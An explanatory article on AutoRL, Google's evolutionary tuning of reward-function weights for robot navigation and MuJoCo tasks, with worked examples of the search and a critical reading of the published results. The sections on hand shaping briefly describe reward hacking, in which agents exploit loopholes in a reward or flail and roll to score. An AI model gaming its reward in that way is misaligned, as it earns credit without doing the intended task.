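# Evolutionary tuning of parameterised reward functions in reinforcement learning (AutoRL), and its dependence on hand-written reward templates

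## Why reward functions need tuning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns what to do from a numerical score, the reward, that it receives as it acts. The rule that calculates this score, called the reward function, seldom works at the first attempt, so people write one, train the program with it, look at the result and adjust the rule. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at Google automated part of this adjustment with a method called AutoRL. A person still writes the components of the reward, and a computer then searches for how much weight to give each one.

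### Learning from reward

In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore define the subject as the problem an agent faces when it must learn how to behave through trial and error in a changing environment. The agent is whatever makes the decisions. For example, in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) trained agents to drive a robot through office buildings to a goal without hitting anything. Five times a second, the agent receives the position of the goal and the distances that a laser scanner measures in 64 directions, and it outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. The rule that turns these inputs into speeds is called the policy, and here it is a neural network. Before training, the numbers inside the network are arbitrary, so the robot drives arbitrarily.

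After every action, the environment returns a new observation and a reward. The learning algorithm uses the rewards to change the policy so that actions with good results become more likely, and the agent drives again. Chiang and colleagues trained each agent for 5 million such steps. Each agent's training took about 12 hours of computing and covered about eleven and a half days of simulated driving.

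Training pushes up the discounted return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead, or 20 seconds for this robot, still counts for 37% of its undiscounted value. At γ = 0.9, it counts for about 0.003%. A discount factor near 1 therefore lets the robot learn to drive away from the goal for a while to get round a corner. The agent has no access to the purpose behind the reward, so if two ways of driving earn the same return, training does not favour either, however different they look to an observer.

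### Why success alone is a poor reward

Chiang and colleagues use a simple true objective, the measure of success people care about. It is 1 when the robot comes within a set distance of the goal and 0 otherwise. It seems natural to use this objective directly as the agent's reward.

An untrained agent almost never earns a reward that is given only for reaching the goal. Researchers call such a reward sparse; a dense reward gives some feedback at most steps. A robot that drives at random usually hits a wall or runs out of time and scores zero, and if every episode scores zero, the learning algorithm cannot tell which behaviour was better. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent must explore until it stumbles onto the goal, which can take prohibitively long. The difficulty varies by task. In navigation, even a poor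 policy sometimes reaches goals that are nearby and unobstructed.

Faust and colleagues also show how a yes-or-no measure discards information about partial progress. In Humanoid Standup, a standard test task, a simulated human figure has to get up off the floor. A strict measure of success would be a height of about 1.4 metres, which few of their agents reached. Many levelled off at about 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, where they had probably learned to sit up or to rise onto one knee. The strict measure would count all of these as failures, with no distinction between them. They were discussing how to score finished agents, but losing this information is at least as serious when the yes-or-no measure is the training reward.

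Sparse rewards can also leave an agent's route unspecified. The overview *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a grid world, a toy map of squares. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, it may wander, because the moves in between carry no penalty. A reward based on distance to the goal encourages direct paths. Discounting already makes an early arrival worth more than a late one, but with a discount factor close to 1 the difference over a few steps is slight.

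A graded measure such as height reached or distance travelled reduces the problem of rare success, but it can also reward unwanted behaviour. Faust and colleagues describe the Humanoid, the same simulated figure with the task of travelling as far or as fast as possible. It might cover plenty of distance by running while flailing its arms or by rolling along the ground, which nobody intended. The formula for the wheeled robot has the same problem because it leaves out smooth driving and how closely the robot may pass a person.

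These failures have different causes. When success is rare, the reward is right but the agent cannot find the behaviour that earns it. The flailing runner has found behaviour that earns a high reward, but the person who wrote the reward left something out. Practitioners treat both failures by adding terms to the reward, so it is easy to lose track of which failure each term is meant to fix.

### Shaping the reward by hand

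This practice is usually called reward shaping. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to animal training, where a trainer gives small extra rewards for steps towards a hard trick. One restricted kind, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but most shaping in practice has no such guarantee. The shaped reward is a proxy that matters only because training on it leads to good results on the true objective.

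For the robot, Chiang and colleagues wrote a proxy reward with six terms, multiplied each by a weight and added them up.

| Reward term | Value at each step | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Step | always 1 | with a negative weight, a charge for time |
| Goal distance | minus the straight-line distance to the goal | draws the robot towards the goal |
| Collision | 1 on hitting an obstacle, otherwise 0 | with a negative weight, a penalty for crashing |
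| Turning | minus the turning speed | discourages spinning |
| Clearance | distance to the nearest obstacle | favours open space |
| Goal | 1 on reaching the goal, otherwise 0 | the true objective, kept as one term among six |

Each term is sensible, but whether their sum is sensible depends on the weights. In this example, with three of the terms and invented numbers, the collision penalty alone determines whether the robot learns to crash, stand still or drive to the goal. The robot loses 1 point per step, gains 100 at the goal and at first loses 50 in a collision, which ends the episode. Episodes last at most 500 steps, and the example ignores discounting for simplicity. A robot that cannot yet find the goal loses 500 points by driving around until time runs out but little more than 50 by driving straight into the nearest wall, so training favours the crash. With a collision penalty of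 1,000, a successful trip of 100 steps scores 0, a crash halfway loses 1,050 points and standing still loses 500, so a robot that crashes on more than about 48% of its trips does better by not moving. With a penalty of 500, trying to reach the goal is better than crashing immediately or standing still once one trip in ten succeeds.

Chiang and colleagues warn that poorly chosen shaped rewards produce agents that exploit the reward function or end the episode early. Ibrahim and colleagues list "deceptive rewards", which favour easy solutions that miss the true objective, and "reward hacking", in which agents find loopholes that earn high rewards without the desired result. Designers understand how to write a good reward in some areas, such as video games, but Chiang and colleagues call it "a black art" for most tasks, including navigation.

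Faust and colleagues describe how designers tune a reward by hand. The designer starts with a simple reward, such as distance travelled, trains a policy and watches what it does. The designer then either adds a term that gives more informative feedback (for the Humanoid, energy spent or how upright the torso is) or changes the weights of the existing terms, and repeats the process until training is tractable and the agent behaves well. Booth and colleagues later documented this kind of trial and error in a survey of practitioners.

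The routine is slow because every pass needs a training run. At 12 hours a run, ten passes for the robot take five days of computing, even with the runs back to back. Results also vary widely from one training run to the next, and even a perfect set-up occasionally fails completely, as Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) note in their survey, *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*. If a designer changes the collision weight, retrains once and gets a worse robot, the cause may be the new weight or chance variation between runs. Refaei Afshar and colleagues cite a recent position paper arguing that the main bottleneck for practical reinforcement learning is now shaping rewards and environments by hand, more than the learning algorithms.

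### Terms, form and weights

The designer in that routine chooses the reward's terms, weights and form. The terms here are collision, turning and clearance, and the weights are the numbers that multiply them. The form is how the reward computes a value from the situation, including how each term measures its quantity and how the terms combine, here by addition. A reward template fixes the terms and the form but leaves the weights open.

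Tuning the weights cannot change the form of the reward terms. The goal-distance term measures straight-line distance and ignores walls, so in a building it can draw the robot into a dead end beside the goal. A smaller weight weakens this pull but doesn't redirect it around the walls. Chiang and colleagues also wrote two versions of the clearance term. For reaching a goal, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle. For following a path, it is a flat penalty that applies only when the robot comes closer than a certain distance to an obstacle. No weight on the first version produces the second. However, a search can tune the distance at which the penalty begins, just as it tunes a weight. How much of a term's form a search can change therefore depends partly on how many adjustable numbers the designer included in the template.

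### Letting a machine find the numbers

Black-box optimisation methods search for good settings for a process without looking inside it. The optimiser proposes a setting, the process runs and returns a score, and the optimiser proposes another setting. The simplest versions choose settings at random or from a regular grid. Parker-Holder and colleagues found that grid search was still the most common choice in reinforcement learning, although it ignores earlier scores. Better optimisers use those scores to choose the next setting. The alternative to black-box optimisation is to calculate how a small change in each number would affect the score and adjust the numbers accordingly. This takes fewer trials but, unlike black-box optimisation, only works if the calculation can be carried through the whole process. For reward weights, each trial is a whole training run plus the scoring of the finished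 agent.

Evolutionary algorithms are black-box optimisers that work on batches of candidates. They score a batch, discard the weak candidates and build the next batch by making small random changes to the strong ones (mutation) or combining two of them (crossover). A candidate can be as simple as a list of six weights. The method suits large computing centres because the candidates in a batch can train in parallel on separate machines. It also more or less requires such a centre, as Parker-Holder and colleagues call inefficiency a key weakness and say that strong results often take thousands of processor cores.

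Hyperparameter tuning is the most common use of such searches in machine learning. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the policy), the discount factor or the size of the network. Reinforcement learning is very sensitive to these choices. According to both surveys, automatic tuning raised the Go program AlphaGo's win rate in games against itself from 50% to 66.5%.

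Faust and colleagues treat reward weights as hyperparameters too, and Refaei Afshar and colleagues count the parameters of a shaped reward among them. The weights fit the definition, but unlike the learning rate, which affects how the agent learns, a collision weight affects what it learns to do. Changing the weights also changes how the return is measured. Doubling every weight doubles every return without changing how the robot drives, so we can't tell much about which robot is better by comparing returns under different weights. A search over reward weights therefore needs a measure of performance separate from the reward, which is the true objective.

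### Two meanings of "AutoRL"

The term AutoRL is ambiguous. Parker-Holder and colleagues use it for the whole field of automated reinforcement learning, meaning any method that automates part of setting up an agent, whether the task design, the learning algorithm, the network or the hyperparameters. They date the earliest such methods to the 1980s. Most of these methods train an agent in an inner loop and use an outer loop to change the settings in response to the results. Refaei Afshar and colleagues define the field similarly and add recent work in which large language models write the reward as program code.

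The Google researchers also called their own method AutoRL, and the name refers to that method below. It is a small part of the field. Parker-Holder and colleagues, including Faust, cover the 2019 paper in one paragraph on reward functions, within a longer discussion of environment design. Refaei Afshar and colleagues classify both Google papers under reward shaping. The 2018 version also tuned the network's layer sizes after it had chosen the reward.

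Faust and Francis (2019), in *Long-Range Robotic Navigation via Automated Reinforcement Learning*, an article for Google's research blog, wrote that "after AutoRL the manual training process is automated". The manual process involved both adding reward terms and changing their weights, and AutoRL automates only the second. Before the first trial, a person has already decided to penalise the robot for turning and to measure its distance to the goal in a straight line. The claim is close to true if tuning the weights was most of the labour, or if good weights can make up for a mediocre choice of terms. If the hard part was knowing what to put in the template, AutoRL has automated only the tedious part of the job.

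## How the search over reward weights works

AutoRL takes a reward template and a true objective, and searches for good values for the template's free parameters. The only way to measure how well a set of values serves the objective is to train an agent with it. Training is slow and partly random, which explains most of the method's design.

### The problem in symbols

Write s for the agent's situation, a for its action and θ (theta) for the list of numbers that the template leaves open. Chiang and colleagues define the reward as a sum of n terms:

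R_θ(s, a) = r₁(s, a, θ₁) + r₂(s, a, θ₂) + … + rₙ(s, a, θₙ)

In the simplest case, each θᵢ is a weight that multiplies a fixed quantity. A θᵢ can also be a parameter within a term, such as the distance at which the path-following clearance penalty begins.

For any θ, the inner loop trains an agent and produces a policy, π_θ. The true objective G scores a whole trajectory, meaning everything that happens in one run from start to finish, while the reward scores single steps. Starting positions vary from run to run, so Faust and colleagues judge a policy by its average score:

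J(π) = the expected value of G over the trajectories that π produces

The outer loop then looks for the setting whose trained policy scores highest:

θ* = argmax over θ of J(π_θ)

When G is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, J is the success rate. For path following, G is the fraction of waypoints (marked points along the route) that the robot reaches. In the later study, on bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator, G is usually distance travelled or height reached.

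These formulas don't require R_θ to resemble G. A reward is good if it produces a good agent, which depends on the learning algorithm, the network and the length of training as well as on the task. If any of these changes, the best θ may change too.

### Earlier searches for rewards

AutoRL addresses a case of the reward design problem, which is to choose a reward for a learning agent so that the agent does well by some separate standard. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the problem in general terms, using an agent, a space of possible reward functions, a distribution of environments and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history in an environment. An optimal reward function is one with the highest expected fitness in that space. In AutoRL, the template defines the space and G serves as the fitness function.

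Singh and colleagues' version scores the agent's history, including the early period when it performs badly, so a reward that makes the agent learn quickly scores higher. AutoRL scores only the finished policy, and learning speed matters there only because training stops after a fixed number of steps.

Their first experiment put an agent on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The reward depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so it had four values to set, and the researchers tried 3,240 settings of them. The best setting gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. It therefore penalised thirst, which does not appear in the fitness function. Every reward that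 beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. Performance peaked when the difference between the two hungry-state values was 0.04, and some other rewards kept thirst low at the expense of fitness.

This is good evidence that a proxy can train a better agent than the objective itself does, at least for a simple learner in a small world. The researchers had also contributed a lot before the search began. The search could find a useful penalty for thirst because they had made thirst one of the reward's two inputs. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis describe a second experiment, in which an agent had to open boxes to get food. They evaluated 54,000 rewards, choosing the candidate values from their own experience with the environment.

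Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, used a genetic search to evolve shaping rewards together with learning hyperparameters, including the learning rate, the discount factor and a temperature that controls how much the agent explores. They tested the method on mountain-car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and on a robot that forages for battery packs. Elfwing's doctoral thesis, *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (2007), which includes an earlier version of the paper, reports that the best mountain-car solution improved initial performance more than tenfold and reached robust policies more than 60 times faster. On the foraging task, a real robot learned about as well as the simulated one when it used the rewards and settings evolved in simulation. The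 mountain-car figures are for the best solution on a small task, and because rewards and learning settings evolved together, the gain can't be attributed to the rewards alone.

Elfwing and colleagues used potential-based shaping, so their search could help an agent reach good behaviour sooner but could not change which policy was best. AutoRL does not have this restriction. Its search can correct a reward under which the wrong behaviour scores highest, but it can also create such a reward.

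Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of search Darwinian because every candidate starts training from scratch. They consider it inefficient, since each generation discards what the last one learned. In the alternative, which they call Lamarckian, agents inherit trained networks. AutoRL also trains every agent from scratch, which probably makes rewards easier to compare. An agent with an inherited network would keep some behaviour learned under its predecessors' rewards, so its score would not depend on a single θ.

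### The algorithm step by step

AutoRL's two main settings are the total number of trials, n_g, and the number that run in parallel, n_mc. Both Google studies used up to 1,000 trials, 100 at a time.

1. Draw n_mc settings of θ at random and start training one agent on each.
2. When an agent finishes, run its policy repeatedly and average the true scores. The MuJoCo study used 50 runs per agent.
3. Store θ, the score and the policy.
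4. Pass all the stored settings and scores to an optimiser, which proposes a new θ. Start a new agent on it.
5. After n_g trials, return the θ and the policy with the highest score.

A new trial starts as soon as an old one ends, so there are no fixed rounds in which a whole population produces the next one. The "population" is the full record of trials. The two papers' names for n_g can therefore be misleading. Chiang and colleagues call it the number of "generations", and Faust and colleagues call it the population size.

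The first step draws θ at random, so each weight needs a range to draw from. The published pseudocode gives 0 to 1 for every weight, yet the weights that Chiang and colleagues report run from about −34 to 16. Presumably each number between 0 and 1 is mapped onto a wider range that somebody chose for that term. The paper doesn't list these ranges, although they are part of the template, just as the terms are. If the range for the collision weight excludes every value that works, the search can't find one, however long it runs.

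The algorithm trains only one agent per setting of the reward weights, and its last step picks the highest of up to 1,000 noisy scores. The winner may therefore rank first partly because of a lucky training run or easy starting positions. If a robot's true success rate is 80%, an estimate from 50 trips has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. Luck in training does no harm if the goal is only a working robot, because AutoRL returns the trained policy itself, but it matters more to someone who wants to reuse the reward, since a second agent trained with the same θ may do worse.

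### An example with six trials

Suppose a robot starts each trip 10 metres from its goal, and a collision ends the trip. The template has two terms. The progress term is the metres gained towards the goal, and the collision term is −10 for a crash. The true score is the share of trips that reach the goal. The numbers below are invented, and the returns are undiscounted.

| Trial | Progress weight | Collision weight | Metres gained per trip | Crashes per trip | Return on its own reward | True score |
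|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 0.60 | 5.7 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7.4 | 0.10 | 3.6 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 0.15 | 5.0 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 0.12 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 0.72 |

For instance, the return for trial 2 is 0.9 × 7.0 − 0.1 × 10 × 0.60 = 5.7. The first three settings are random. In trial 1 the robot learns to stay almost still, and in trial 2 it charges ahead and crashes on most trips. The optimiser uses these scores to pick the other three settings, and AutoRL keeps trial 5.

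A search that ranked the trials by return would have kept trial 6 and placed trial 5 fifth out of six. Trial 5 has a low return mainly because its weights are small. Doubling both weights would raise the return for the same driving to 6.4, the highest in the table. Rescaling the returns would not make them comparable, because the ratio between the weights also changes from trial to trial.

The table also shows that the weights can affect what a robot learns without changing which behaviour scores highest. Trial 5's robot gains the most ground with few crashes, and if we score its driving with the weights of any other trial, it scores higher than the robot that trained on those weights. Under trial 2's weights, for example, it would score 7.9, while trial 2's own robot scores 5.7. Trial 2's reward was already higher for careful driving than for reckless driving, but training on it did not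 produce careful driving, perhaps because the small crash penalty gave too weak a signal early on.

The true scores are comparable only if the true objective stays the same from trial to trial, and it is not clear that it does in the path-following task. Chiang and colleagues count a waypoint as reached when the robot comes within a certain radius of it, and AutoRL tunes that radius. As the formulas stand, a wider radius raises the true score even if the robot drives no better. The team found that the agents learned good behaviour only once the search covered waypoint spacing and radius, and they suggest that the tuning gives credit for what is feasible on that particular robot. They may be right, but the score would be easier to trust if the final measurement used a fixed radius, and the paper does not specify one.

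### Tuning the network afterwards

The navigation version of AutoRL has a second phase, which keeps the best reward fixed and repeats the search with θ now holding the number of units in each layer of the agent's two neural networks. The number of layers does not change. The actor network is the policy, and the critic network, which is used only in training, estimates future reward.

Chiang and colleagues separate the phases because the number of possible settings grows exponentially with the number of things to tune. Their point-to-point agent has six reward weights and seven layer sizes. With ten possible values for each, a joint search would have ten trillion combinations, while the separate searches have one million and ten million. The drawback is that the first phase finds a reward that suits the initial network, and a different network might do better with another reward.

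In this phase the search ranks agents by their return on the frozen reward, without using the true objective. These returns are comparable because every agent now trains on the same reward. They may also be more informative than the success rate, because they can separate two robots that reach the goal equally often but differ in how closely they pass obstacles. But any fault in the frozen reward now affects both training and selection. If the reward favours staying in open space even when that means reaching the goal less often, the second phase will select networks that are good at staying in open space. Faust and colleagues left this phase out of the MuJoCo study and tuned only the reward.

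### Choosing the next setting

In step 4, the search uses past results. Both studies did this with Vizier, Google's internal service for black-box optimisation. The navigation study ran it with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), and the MuJoCo study ran it with Gaussian process bandits.

CMA-ES keeps a cloud of probability over the space of settings and draws candidates from it. The tutorial *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) gives the sampling rule:

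x = m + σ · z, where z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance C

Here m is the centre of the cloud, σ is its overall size and C is its shape. After scoring a batch, the algorithm sorts the candidates from best to worst and moves the centre to a weighted average of them. *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (2026) specifies the usual weights, which sum to 1 and depend only on rank.

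Take the first three trials in the example as one batch, with a weight of 0.7 for the best and 0.3 for the second best. (Real batches are larger.) The best is trial 3 at (0.6, 0.8) and the second is trial 2 at (0.9, 0.1), so the new centre is

0.7 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.3 × (0.9, 0.1) = (0.69, 0.59)

Trials 4 to 6 are typical of candidates sampled from a fairly wide distribution around this point. The two best are trials 5 and 6, and applying the same calculation to them moves the centre to (0.52, 0.33). The update uses only the ranks of the scores, so the step would be the same if trial 5 had scored 0.99 instead of 0.80.

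CMA-ES then adjusts the size and shape of the cloud. According to *Theoretical foundation for CMA-ES from information geometric perspective* (2012), part of this adjustment uses evolution paths, which are running records of how successive successful steps relate to one another. The cloud grows when the centre keeps moving in the same direction, so the search takes larger steps, and shrinks when the moves cancel out. The shape matters for reward weights because their effects are linked. In the example, (0.4, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.6) rank behaviours identically, so good settings tend to lie along a line through the origin. CMA-ES can stretch its cloud along such a line, whereas a search that varied each weight independently would keep moving off it.

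A Gaussian process bandit builds a statistical model of the score as a function of θ. For every untried setting, the model gives a predicted score μ(θ) and an uncertainty σ(θ), which is small near settings already tried and large far away from them. The standard rule picks the setting with the highest optimistic estimate:

next θ = argmax of μ(θ) + √β · σ(θ)

A larger β makes the search favour uncertain settings more. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm*, give 1.8 as Vizier's value for √β. Suppose that after six trials the model predicts 0.79 for a setting close to trial 5, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.70 for a setting in an unexplored corner, with an uncertainty of 0.10. The optimistic estimates are 0.826 and 0.88, so the bandit tries the corner. If the result is poor, the prediction and the uncertainty there both fall, and the search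 returns to settings near trial 5.

Song and colleagues describe several additions to this rule, though the 2024 version may differ from the one Faust and colleagues used. Two of them suit reward tuning well. With 100 agents in training, the plain rule would keep proposing nearly the same setting until a new score arrived. Vizier therefore lowers the uncertainty around unfinished trials as if they had finished, which spreads out the proposals. It also compresses very bad scores before fitting the model, because some rewards produce agents that fail completely, and a few of these scores could otherwise obscure the differences among the good settings.

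Faust and colleagues call their method evolutionary and use the phrase "evolving rewards" in their paper's title. The term fits CMA-ES, which samples a varied batch of candidates, selects the better ones and builds the next batch from them. It fits the MuJoCo study only loosely, because a Gaussian process bandit has no parents or offspring. The 2024 version of Vizier does use an evolutionary algorithm, modelled on the movement of fireflies, to find the highest point of the optimistic estimate. But that algorithm evaluates its guesses with the statistical model, which takes almost no computation, and trains no agents.

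The choice of optimiser has little effect on how much the search depends on the template. Both methods take scored lists of numbers and return another list of the same length. Neither uses information about what the numbers represent, so neither can detect that a term is missing.

### What the search costs

A search with n_g trials, n_mc at a time, takes about n_g / n_mc times as long as one training run and needs n_mc processors. Training one agent for the navigation robot takes 12 hours, so 1,000 trials run 100 at a time should take 120 hours, or five days. A second phase of the same size would double this. Chiang and colleagues report 12 days for training 1,000 agents. They also concede that the method "is not sample efficient". Together, the 1,000 agents use 5 billion steps, or more than 30 years of simulated driving.

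Using more machines shortens the search but gives the optimiser fewer results to use when choosing each trial. While n_mc agents are training, their scores are unknown, so the optimiser chooses trial i using only i − n_mc results. In the Google studies, it chose trial 101 using the result of just one finished agent. The table shows this trade-off for 1,000 trials of 12 hours each.

| Trials in parallel (n_mc) | Time for the whole search | Trials chosen at random | Scores known when the last trial starts |
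|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 days | 1 | 999 |
| 10 | 50 days | 10 | 990 |
| 100 | 5 days | 100 | 900 |
| 500 | 1 day | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 12 hours | 1,000 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the method is plain random search, because no trial can draw on earlier scores. This is why Chiang and colleagues say n_mc must be much smaller than n_g. With 100 trials running in parallel, nine-tenths of the trials can draw on earlier scores, and the search still finishes in days. A laboratory with ten machines would need 50 days for the same search, or would have to run only 100 trials.

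## Experiments on robot navigation

Chiang and colleagues tested AutoRL on two tasks for a robot in an office building, driving to a goal a few metres away and following a long path drawn by a separate planner. They published the study in two versions with different results, so it matters which version a number comes from. The 2018 version, *Learning Navigation Behaviors End to End*, called the method Shaped-DDPG. The 2019 journal version introduced the name AutoRL.

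### The two tasks

In the point-to-point task, the goal is 5 to 10 metres away. It may be round a corner, but not in another room several hallways away. The task uses the six-term template set out earlier, and the true objective is to reach the goal, though it is unclear how close the robot has to get. The required distance is 0.5 metres in the first version of the paper, while the journal version gives 0.25 metres in the text and 1.0 metres in its table of parameters.

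In the path-following task, the robot has to follow a planner's route without hitting anything. The test routes join points at least 35 metres apart. Each route is converted into evenly spaced waypoints, which the robot has to reach in order. The true objective is the fraction of waypoints it reaches.

The path-following template has four terms:

- a constant 1 at every step
- the straight-line distance to the first waypoint not yet reached
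- 1 on a collision
- 1 whenever the robot is closer to an obstacle than a clearance threshold

Besides the four weights, the search tunes distances such as the waypoint spacing and the radius within which a waypoint counts as reached. The spacing also determines how much of the route ahead the robot can see, because it observes only the next few waypoints. With three waypoints in view, a robot at the start of a route sees 3 metres of it if the waypoints are 1 metre apart, and 1.5 metres if they are half a metre apart.

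### The robot and its training

The simulated robot is a disc with a radius of 0.3 metres. It can drive forwards at up to 1 metre per second but backwards at only 0.2. Its laser scanner covers 220 degrees, so it cannot detect obstacles directly behind the robot. The policy receives the last three sets of readings. The simulator adds random errors to the laser distances (typically 0.3 metres), to the robot's estimate of its own position and to the speeds it actually drives.

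The learning algorithm is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains an actor network and a critic network together. The actor chooses the robot's speeds, and training shifts its choices towards speeds the critic rates higher. This suits a robot whose speeds can take any value in a range. But the method is fragile, because an actor trained on a critic's wrong ratings collects misleading experience, from which the critic then learns. Chiang and colleagues describe DDPG as an unstable learner, which is part of their case for automatic tuning.

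All training took place on one floor of 23 by 18 metres, taken from a real building plan, with no moving obstacles.

In the first version of their paper, Chiang and colleagues describe the 12 days of training for their 1,000 agents as the simulated experience of each agent, which matches the eleven and a half days of driving in 5 million steps. The figure is easy to mistake for computing time, since two phases of five days each would take ten. In that version, they give the computing time only as "several days". A later study by some of the same researchers, which also trained 100 agents over 10 generations, took about seven days.

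### Success in training and in new buildings

In the first version, the best path-following agent scored 0.56 on the true objective in training, compared with 0.26 for an agent with hand-tuned settings. The corresponding point-to-point scores were 0.90 and 0.54. The winning scores are probably somewhat inflated because they are the best of many trials, so the tests in three unseen buildings, up to 183 metres long, are more informative.

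These tests also included methods that do not learn. In an artificial potential field, the goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. The robot moves in the direction of the combined force and can get stuck in a corner where the forces cancel. The dynamic window approach repeatedly compares the speeds the robot could reach in the next moment and picks the one with the best short-term outcome. The journal version's success rates, averaged over the buildings, are as follows.

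| Task | AutoRL | Hand-tuned DDPG | Best non-learned method | AutoRL's gain over hand-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path following | 98.7% | 88.3% | 80% | 10.4 points |
| Point-to-point | 89% | 86.5% | about 71% (implied by the 26% gain) | 2.5 points |

The journal version's main claim is that its policies are 23% and 26% more successful than the comparison methods. Both figures are relative gains over the best non-learned method (for the first, 98.7 / 80 = 1.23). Faust and Francis repeat the larger figure on Google's blog as "26% more successful than other navigation methods". The chart beside that claim also includes hand-tuned DDPG, which is the relevant comparison for judging the value of automated reward tuning. AutoRL beats it by only 2.5 points, or 3% in relative terms.

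The point-to-point gain may also be noise. Each simulated evaluation used 100 runs, so each method had about 300 runs across three buildings, and the difference between two such success rates has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The path-following gain is about five times its standard error, and it is also large in practice, with failures falling from 11.7% of trips to 1.3%. Neither calculation includes variation between training runs, and a second hand-tuned agent might have done better or worse than the first.

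The first version reported very different results on the point-to-point task. The tuned policy had the highest success rate in every building and beat the hand-tuned one by up to 56%, and even the potential field did slightly better than hand-tuning. These results are hard to reconcile with the journal version's average gap of 2.5 points, so the hand-tuned agent, the test or both must have changed between versions. The most likely explanation is a stronger baseline, because the journal version's hand-tuned agent follows a design from the same group's earlier navigation system. If so, much of AutoRL's original advantage on this task came from comparison with a poorly tuned reward, and more careful manual tuning removed most of it.

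### How the policies drove

The hand-tuned agents twirled, alternating between forward and reverse motion. This lengthened their paths and caused collisions, because the scanner does not cover the area behind the robot. The AutoRL-tuned agents drove smoothly forwards in both tasks.

The path-following case is more interesting because tuning the parameters apparently removed the twirling, even though the template has no term for turning or reversing. Twirling wastes steps and leads to crashes, so it was never a good way to earn this reward, and the better settings probably helped training find driving that the reward already favoured. Tuning can help a lot in such cases, but it is less clear that it would help with a fault that earns reward.

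Chiang and colleagues also examined catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent performs well partway through training and then gets worse. Faust and Francis list its absence as a benefit of AutoRL. In the first version's learning curves for path following, the best agent after the reward search still shows signs of forgetting, but the best agent after the network search does not. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the network's layer sizes or from a lucky run, and one curve for each phase is not enough to tell which.

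Robustness to sensor errors has little to do with reward tuning either. Both tuned policies kept working when the typical laser error rose to 1 metre, more than three times the robot's radius, while the potential field did badly. But the hand-tuned DDPG agent was also robust to noise. The learned policies were all trained on noisy readings, and all map those readings directly to speeds.

To test how the robots handled moving obstacles, the team simulated up to 40 pedestrians in a building of 60 by 47 metres. Path following got slightly worse as pedestrians were added, but always performed better than the potential field method. Point-to-point success depended on the distance to the goal and barely on the number of pedestrians, so walls and furniture caused most of its failures. The simulated pedestrians also tried to avoid the robot, which could have made the test too easy. To check this,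 the team ran a robot that followed its path and ignored the pedestrians, and it never succeeded.

### Waypoint spacing and radius

Path following worked well only after the search included waypoint spacing and radius. While tuning by hand, Chiang and colleagues had found that path following was very sensitive to both.

If a waypoint's radius is too small, a robot with a position error of 0.1 metres may narrowly miss it. Waypoints count only in order, and the distance term still measures to the missed one, so the reward then encourages the robot to go back towards a point it has already passed. A larger radius counts the near miss as reaching the waypoint, but one that is too large lets the robot cut corners that the route deliberately goes round. Waypoint spacing involves a similar compromise between seeing far enough ahead and keeping to the route.

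This is probably the study's most useful observation about templates, though the team reports it in a few sentences of discussion without figures. While spacing and radius were fixed, a search over the four weights could at best have found the best weights for a poor pair of distances. Its output would not have shown that the waypoints were the problem. People discovered that by watching agents fail, then added both distances to the search, and AutoRL chose their values.

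### The weights

In a follow-up study, *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL*, Francis, Faust and colleagues (2019) used AutoRL to tune the same six-term template for a two-wheeled robot and a different template for a car-like one. Unlike the AutoRL paper, the study gives the range that the search allowed for each weight.

| Reward term | Search range | Two-wheeled robot | Car-like robot |
|---|---|---|---|
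| Goal | 0 to 100 | 62.0 | 0.82 |
| Goal distance (negative) | 0 to 1 | 0.38 | not used |
| Progress towards the goal | 0 to 5 | not used | 2.03 |
| Collision | −100 to 0 | −57.90 | −1.80 |
| Clearance | 0 to 1 | 0.67 | not used |
| Step | −1 to 0 | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| Turning speed (negative) | 0 to 1 | 0.415 | not used |
| Backward speed (negative) | −1 to 0 | not used | −0.64 |

The ranges fix the sign of every weight, so the search could adjust the size of the collision penalty but not turn it into a reward. These preset ranges also allow a collision penalty a hundred times as large as the step penalty.

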